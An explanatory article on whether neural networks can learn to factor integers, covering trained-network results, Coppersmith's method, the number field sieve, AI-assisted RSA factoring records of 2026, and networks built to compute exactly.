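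These checks are not enough to make the search efficient. For each possible beginning of p, dividing n by p leaves only a few possible beginnings of q, but the number of beginnings of p still doubles with every bit, so the network has to identify the right ones. In tests on lightly trained networks, with beams of up to 1,024 partial answers, the search solved about 15.5 per cent of the problems with 16-bit factors and none with 28-bit factors. For each number with 16-bit factors, a beam of 1,024 needs on the order of 100,000 runs of the network, while trial division needs at most 32,768 divisions.

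### Completing half a factor

A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can complete a prime factor in polynomial time if about half of its leading bits are known. A small example shows the idea. Suppose someone knows that 8051 has a prime factor p between 96 and 98, and writes it as p = 96 + x, where x is 0, 1 or 2. Since p divides both 8051 and 96 + x, it also divides

$$8051-83(96+x)=83-83x.$$

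For the allowed values of x, the right-hand side lies between −83 and 83. The only multiple of p in that range is 0, because p is at least 96. Therefore x = 1 and p = 97.

Coppersmith's method uses polynomials of higher degree in the same way. It uses lattice reduction to efficiently find combinations with small coefficients. This lets x be much larger, with up to about half as many bits as p.

For 34-bit factors, O'Donoghue and colleagues needed 18 correct leading bits of either factor and used Coppersmith's method to recover the other 16. The method also makes factoring easier without a network. A prime exactly 34 bits long starts with 1, so its first 18 bits have only 131,072 possible values, and trying the method on each would factor any product of two such primes.

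### The 68-bit result

The study's headline result is the factorisation of a 68-bit number, up from the previous record of 56 bits for trained networks. The 12-billion-weight network produced one pair of guesses for each of 15,523 unseen 68-bit semiprimes, using 500 steps and no beam search. It factored none of them by itself, but Coppersmith's method completed one, 182990651592147505079 = 15850613929 × 11544704351, because the first 19 bits of the network's guess for the smaller factor were correct.

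O'Donoghue and colleagues compared this result with a baseline without learning. Both factors are below 2^34, so the larger one lies between √n and 2^34. The baseline picks a random whole number in this range as the larger factor, whether or not it divides n exactly, then divides n by it and rounds down to get the smaller factor. The table shows how many of the 15,523 numbers had at least one guess with the given number of correct leading bits. The last column gives the expected count if every bit after the leading 1 were a coin toss.

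| Correct leading bits | Network | Baseline (expected) | Coin tosses (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 15,489 | 15,523 | 11,642 |
| At least 4 | 7,957 | 7,427 | 3,638 |
| At least 8 | 701 | 609 | 242 |
| At least 10 | 189 | 152 | 61 |
| At least 14 | 14 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| At least 16 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| At least 18 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The baseline has 0.62 expected successes, so it would factor at least one number about 46 per cent of the time. One success is therefore no evidence that the network can factor 68-bit numbers, and O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute it to chance. Beyond the fourth bit, the network's count roughly halves with each additional bit, as it would if the network were guessing.

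The network's lead over the baseline at ten bits, 189 to 152, is about three standard deviations, so it is probably not just luck. Part of the lead may come from guessing the two factors separately. In the baseline, one factor determines the other, so both guesses tend to be right or wrong together, whereas the network can miss one factor and still come close to the other. In the network's one success, its guess for the larger factor matched only 8 leading bits, although dividing n by its guess for the smaller factor would have given the larger one almost as precisely.

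### Extrapolating to RSA keys

A 325-million-weight network trained on factors of 15, 16, 17 and 18 bits needed roughly twice as much training for each additional factor bit. Larger networks helped only a little and not consistently. Each additional bit also almost doubles the number of primes, but multiplies the number of pairs of primes by about 3.5. The trend is therefore consistent with the network having to learn about each prime separately, though four sizes are too few to establish this.

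A 1,024-bit RSA key has two 512-bit factors. The 15-bit network trained on 1.64 billion examples, and doubling that number for each of the 497 additional bits would require about 7 × 10^158 examples. For comparison, the usual formula for the number field sieve, without its correction term, gives about 10^26 steps for a 1,024-bit number.

The figure of 10^158 is a very rough estimate, because it extrapolates from three observed doublings to 497. If the number of training examples grew by a factor of 1.9 per bit instead of 2, the total would be about 10^11 times smaller. The conclusion that this method is impractical for RSA is much more secure, because average growth would have to be only about 5 per cent per bit to keep the total below 10^20 examples.

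The extrapolation may also underestimate the training required. It holds the average loss per bit constant, but a longer factor has more bits that all have to be right. However, the extrapolation would no longer apply if a network learned a better algorithm, and a trend for one training method can't rule that out.

The same trend suggests that the larger networks had far too little training. The 20-bit network should need 32 times as much training as the 15-bit network, but it received only about three and a half times as much. The 34-bit network should need about 500,000 times as much, but it received almost the same amount as the 15-bit network. Its failure is therefore expected from the trend and is not evidence of a separate limit at 34 bits.

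### Why partial credit misleads

A network can predict most of the bits in these training problems without being able to factor anything. On average, one third of the factor bits are visible, so copying those and guessing the rest would give 66.7 per cent accuracy. The masked blocks in the two factors usually cover different positions, so simple arithmetic can recover more bits. For example, 8051 ends in 11 in binary, so if the last two bits of p are visible and are 01, the last two bits of q must be 11.

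O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that such rules give an accuracy of 73.2 per cent. In a series of shorter training runs, networks levelled off at about this accuracy for factors of 24 bits or more. They had learned to use the visible bits but made almost no progress when both factors were fully masked, which is the actual factoring problem. In the main experiments, no network factored any test numbers until its loss fell below the level these rules can reach.

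A wrong pair of factors can also have a product close to the target. Freivalds and colleagues give the example of 3,776,028,761, which is 59,393 × 63,577. Their network proposed 59,229 × 63,789, which gives 3,778,158,681. The two products differ in only 4 of 32 bits, but the proposed factors have 13 wrong bits out of 32, and neither is prime. There is no obvious way to get from this pair to the correct one. A close product mainly shows that the factors are about the right size.

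A network can also get most of the steps right and still fail to factor a number. In *Searching for Primes* (2026), a network learned to imitate moves in a game whose complete solution reveals a number's factors. One version chose about 91 per cent of individual moves correctly but solved no games. Each game takes roughly 70 moves, so if errors were independent, that version would play a perfect game only about once in 700 attempts. The paper also argues that choosing the right moves is as hard as factoring the number.

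Correct leading bits are more useful, because Coppersmith's method can recover a whole factor from the leading half of its bits. But ten correct leading bits are far fewer than the roughly 256 needed for a 512-bit factor. If predictions of the remaining bits are no better than guesses, each further bit needed halves the chance of success.

### Text that only a codebreaker could predict

Language models encounter factoring problems in ordinary text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) suggests that the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list could choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it would have to factor the product to predict the next number with certainty.

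His other example is a hash followed by the text that produced it. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string, is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The writer only has to compute the hash, but a perfect predictor would have to recover the text from it.

Yudkowsky answers the argument that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. His examples show that the training objective sets no such limit, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He does not claim that training would produce the required ability, and he says that GPT obviously would not predict the factors of large numbers.

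The training objective rewards factoring. There are about 2^502 primes with exactly 512 bits, so a model that cannot factor has to spread its prediction over them and incurs roughly 500 bits of loss on each example that gives a product of two such primes followed by the factors. A model that could factor would avoid almost all of that loss. But gradient descent can learn to factor only if small changes to the weights lower the loss along the way. O'Donoghue and colleagues trained networks on billions of products with their factors, and at 34 bits the networks learned little more than the approximate sizes of the primes. There may also be no efficient factoring algorithm for a model to learn, whereas a small circuit can compute the RSA functions that Kearns and Valiant studied.

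According to a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a trained model asked to produce a hash followed by its source text would write a random string that looks like a hash, then unrelated text. The model could in principle choose a text internally, compute its hash, and write the hash before the text, but training to predict existing documents does not favour this strategy. Nothing before the hash in a document shows which text the author chose. A model that committed to one possible text would usually give the actual hash almost no probability and incur a large loss. Its expected loss is lower if it gives each possible character of the hash an equal probability.

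## Handing exact work to a program

A language model that has never trained on factoring examples can still factor the 68-bit numbers that defeated the largest trained network. It can write a short program that uses Pollard's rho method, and an ordinary computer will finish in about a second. The network chooses the algorithm and writes it down, and the processor executes it. Trial division is an even shorter program, here in Python:

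```python
def smallest_factor(n):
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return d
        d = d + 1
    return n
```

For 8051, the program returns 83. Python integers have no fixed maximum length, so the program works for any number that fits in memory. In a chain of thought, the model has to get more steps right as the input grows. Here it writes seven lines whether the number has four digits or 400, and the processor repeats the loop with almost no errors.

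In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues tested a language model on school maths word problems, then on the same problems with larger numbers of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from about 66 per cent to under 25 per cent when the model reasoned in words, but only from 72 to about 61 per cent when it wrote a program for a computer to run.

The program still has to be correct. If the model wrote `<` instead of `<=` in the third line, the program would fail only on squares of primes, for example returning 49 instead of 7 for 49. There are 168 such squares below a million, so a test on 1,000 random numbers below a million would miss the mistake about 85 per cent of the time. Unlike a table of weights, seven lines of code are short enough for a person to read and prove correct for every input. A second program can check each answer by multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime, and both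 checks take polynomial time.

The model also has to pass the correct number to the program. A 2,048-bit number has 617 digits, so a model that miscopied one digit in 10,000 would get about 6 per cent of such numbers wrong. The program can avoid this by reading the number from a file.

Executing an algorithm exactly does not make it faster. For a 1,024-bit semiprime, the loop above could run about 2^512 (roughly 10^154) times, so at that size the model's choice of algorithm matters most.

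### How the number field sieve works

The best methods for factoring a large number n look for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). Unless n divides x − y or x + y, the greatest common divisor of x − y and n is a proper factor of n. This is easy for 8051, because 8051 = 90² − 7², which gives the factors 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97.

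For large numbers, such a lucky square is too rare to rely on finding, so the quadratic sieve combines several squares whose remainders are not themselves squares. Take n = 1649. Divided by n, 41² leaves remainder 32 and 43² leaves remainder 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives the factorisation 1649 = 17 × 97.

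To find such combinations, a program collects remainders that have only small prime factors, which number theorists call smooth. Here 32 is 2⁵ and 200 is 2³ × 5². A product is a square when every prime appears in it an even number of times, so the program only has to track whether each exponent is odd or even. It can then choose which remainders to multiply by solving a system of equations modulo 2 with elimination, the same method that recovers the secret subset in a parity problem. *cuda-mpqs*, by Heinrichs and Januszewski, describes a quadratic sieve that runs entirely on graphics processors (GPUs) and that factored a 512-bit challenge number in July 2026.

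The number field sieve makes the numbers that have to be smooth smaller. It starts with a polynomial whose value at some whole number is a multiple of n. For 8051, one choice is f(x) = x³ + 2x + 11, because f(20) = 8051. Let α be a root of f. Any equation built from α and whole numbers by adding and multiplying stays true modulo 8051 if 20 replaces α. The method then has four stages:

1. The program searches for a polynomial that will produce many smooth numbers.
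2. For many pairs of small whole numbers a and b, it tests whether two numbers are both smooth. One is a − 20b. The other is a³ + 2ab² + 11b³, which describes how a − bα factors. The pair a = −1, b = 1 passes, because it gives −21 = −3 × 7 and 8 = 2³. This stage is the sieving, and each success is a relation.
3. Linear algebra modulo 2 selects a set of relations whose product is a square both among the ordinary integers and among the expressions in α.
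4. The program takes both square roots and replaces α with 20 in the second one. This gives x and y, and usually a factor after a few attempts.

As O'Donoghue and colleagues give it, the running time for a number n is

$$\exp\left((\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\,(c+\varepsilon)\,(\ln n)^{1/3}\right),\qquad c=(64/9)^{1/3}\approx1.923,$$

where ε is an unknown term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a 1,024-bit number, ln n is about 709.8 and its cube root is 8.92. The other factor, (ln ln n)^(2/3), is 3.506. Dropping the unknown term gives exp(1.923 × 8.92 × 3.506) = exp(60.14), or about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

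That figure is not a realistic operation count. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, took about 2,700 core-years on 2.1 GHz processors. That is about 1.8 × 10^20 clock cycles, whereas the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula is more reliable for comparing numbers of similar size, because much of the error cancels.

### The records of September 2026

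RSA-250 held the record for six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account, reports that Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the RSA-250 record, with the sieving and linear algebra moved to GPUs. Cognition's coding agents, named Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs.

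The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the linear algebra used a matrix with about 656 million rows. Sieving took 3,813 of roughly 4,900 GPU-days. Lu put the cost at about $414,000 and estimated that sieving was ten times cheaper than with the best previously public methods.

Before this account appeared, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently used no AI and had probably tested random primes. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, so testing them at random would have had no realistic chance of success.

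Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) credits the company's model Claude and lists both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication. Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). In November, Lu also factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

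The table compares these numbers with two common key lengths, using the running-time formula without its unknown term.

| Number | Bits | Estimated work (RSA-250 = 1) | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 | 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 6.8 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024-bit key | 1,024 | 200 | none public |
| 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | 2.4 × 10^11 | none public |

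All three records used the same algorithm. The AI systems lowered the cost of running it, partly by making GPU versions quicker to write. At this size, a tenfold cut in cost makes it possible to factor numbers about 80 bits longer on the same budget. A 2,048-bit key is 1,152 bits longer than RSA-896, and *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that factoring one would take about 10^12 GPU-years.

Besides writing the code, someone has to choose parameters and work out how they affect the running time. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex could program every step of that algorithm but could not carry out the full analysis with any autonomy. People also directed the AI agents used in the record computations, and the available accounts do not precisely separate the human and AI contributions.

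### Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys

By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. At the average price Lu reported, this would cost about $28 million if the linear algebra scaled as well as the sieving. Such keys are obsolete, but some old systems still use them.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one applies to forging signatures and the other to factoring. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries.

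Forging an RSA signature does not require factoring the public modulus N. The signature on a number a is a^d modulo N, where d is the secret exponent. Multiplying the signatures on a and b therefore gives a valid signature on ab, and an attacker with enough signatures may be able to combine them into one the owner never issued. Real systems format messages before signing them to make this difficult. The forgery result is therefore not progress on factoring. The factoring result reduced the resources needed for an attack that was already possible in principle.

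### Google's proof

The estimated running time of the number field sieve rests partly on unproved assumptions, including that the numbers it tests are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. *A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014) points out that people who want to break codes use the fastest method even if nobody has proved how fast it is. Theorists therefore track the best proved running times separately.

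Google Research improved that record on 25 November 2026. Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, explains the result with the standard notation

$$L_N[\alpha,c]=\exp\left(c(\ln N)^{\alpha}(\ln\ln N)^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

L[α, c] is polynomial in the number of digits when α = 0 and exponential when α = 1. The best earlier proved bound was L[1/2, 1], and the number field sieve's estimated time is L[1/3, 1.923]. Google's paper proves L[1/3, c] for some c below 105. The algorithm's answer is always correct, but its running time varies because it makes random choices, so the bound is on the expected time for the worst input.

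The improvement lies entirely in what is proved. At 1,024 bits, a constant of 105 gives an upper bound of about 10^1,426 steps, far worse than trial division. The new bound with c = 105 equals the old one when

$$\ln N=105^6\,\ln\ln N,$$

which happens at about 60 trillion bits. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, cites the same figure from an independent audit. Recommended key lengths already assume that the number field sieve is as fast as its estimate, so the proof does not affect them, as a cryptography executive quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) points out.

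Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4, produced the paper from a single prompt. Some agents attempt proofs, others look for mistakes, and another sets the strategy. A second Cogentic paper proves a subexponential bound for factoring without random choices. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, calls this the first such bound, but Rousseau had already proved a bound below every fixed exponential in October.

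Rousseau's algorithm counts how many divisors of a number begin with given bits. The number 8051 has two seven-bit divisors, 1010011 and 1100001. Exactly one begins with 10, so the smaller prime factor must begin with 10, and further counts determine its remaining bits. The counting uses the method that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Claude Opus 5.5 generated the proof of about 35,000 lines, which the human contributors did not read. They audited the 13-line theorem statement and left the rest to Lean, a program that checks proofs. In the factoring records, too, a network supplies the ideas and an exact program checks whether they are correct.

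### Undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Their statement named no algorithm and described no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

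The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. It told them to remove several unapproved methods, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that cannot yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend this if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key length. However, the recommendation is only weak evidence that it knows of no such attack, because it may also want to avoid revealing what it knows in public guidance.

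Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day, also without naming the algorithms. It had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Martin reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was separate from Anthropic's published work on lattice cryptography but would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and the centre kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

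Stone (2026) reports in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* that, as of 5 December, no laboratory had announced a break of 2,048-bit RSA and nobody had published evidence of one. Factoring therefore remains hard for every published classical method. The agencies' statements neither confirm nor rule out a better unpublished method.

### Building exactness into the network

A network could also contain a program instead of calling one. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that translates programs in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. The weights are not trained, so gradient descent cannot find the wrong rule. But someone has to supply the program, and the user has to fix the possible tokens and the maximum input length before compiling. The network is exact only up to that length, and only if its rounding errors stay small.

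A more flexible design puts the program in the input. Also in 2023, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues set the weights of a 13-layer transformer by hand so that it acts as a small computer. Its input contains a list of instructions and a memory. Each pass executes one instruction, and an outer loop feeds the result back in. The same weights can run many programs, but a larger memory needs longer addresses and therefore longer vectors. The design assumes precise arithmetic and an outer loop that runs until the program halts.

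Two papers from 2025 prove that training can find exact solutions under special conditions. In the first, George Giapitzakis, Artur Back de Luca and Kimon Fountoulakis study the task of rearranging k bits in a fixed order. They train networks with one hidden layer on only the k strings that contain a single 1. For 30 bits, that is 30 of about a billion possible inputs. Each network starts from different random weights, so its outputs contain random errors. Averaging many networks reduces these errors, and rounding the average to 0 or 1 then gives the exact answer with high probability. The number of networks needed to get every input right grows roughly as k².

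*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, extends the method to binary addition, binary multiplication, and an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is negative. This instruction alone is enough to build any program, given enough memory. The number of training examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs.

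Both proofs assume a fixed number of bits and infinitely wide networks, whose training can be described exactly. The second proof also needs training examples that isolate the rule for each bit, so someone who already knows the algorithm has to design them. It therefore shows that gradient descent can learn to execute a known procedure exactly, but not that it would discover the procedure from questions and answers. The small networks that Papazov and colleagues trained on a grid of symbols are finite and handle inputs of any length, but they too learned from records of a known procedure.

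An exact network could be useful where no outside program is available, or where later training has to adjust the computation. For large calculations, it is an inefficient substitute for a processor. Giannou's design executes one instruction per full pass through 13 layers, which involves many thousands of arithmetic operations. Such a network could in principle run the number field sieve without error, but it would have to execute as many instructions as an ordinary computer, and each would take much more computation.
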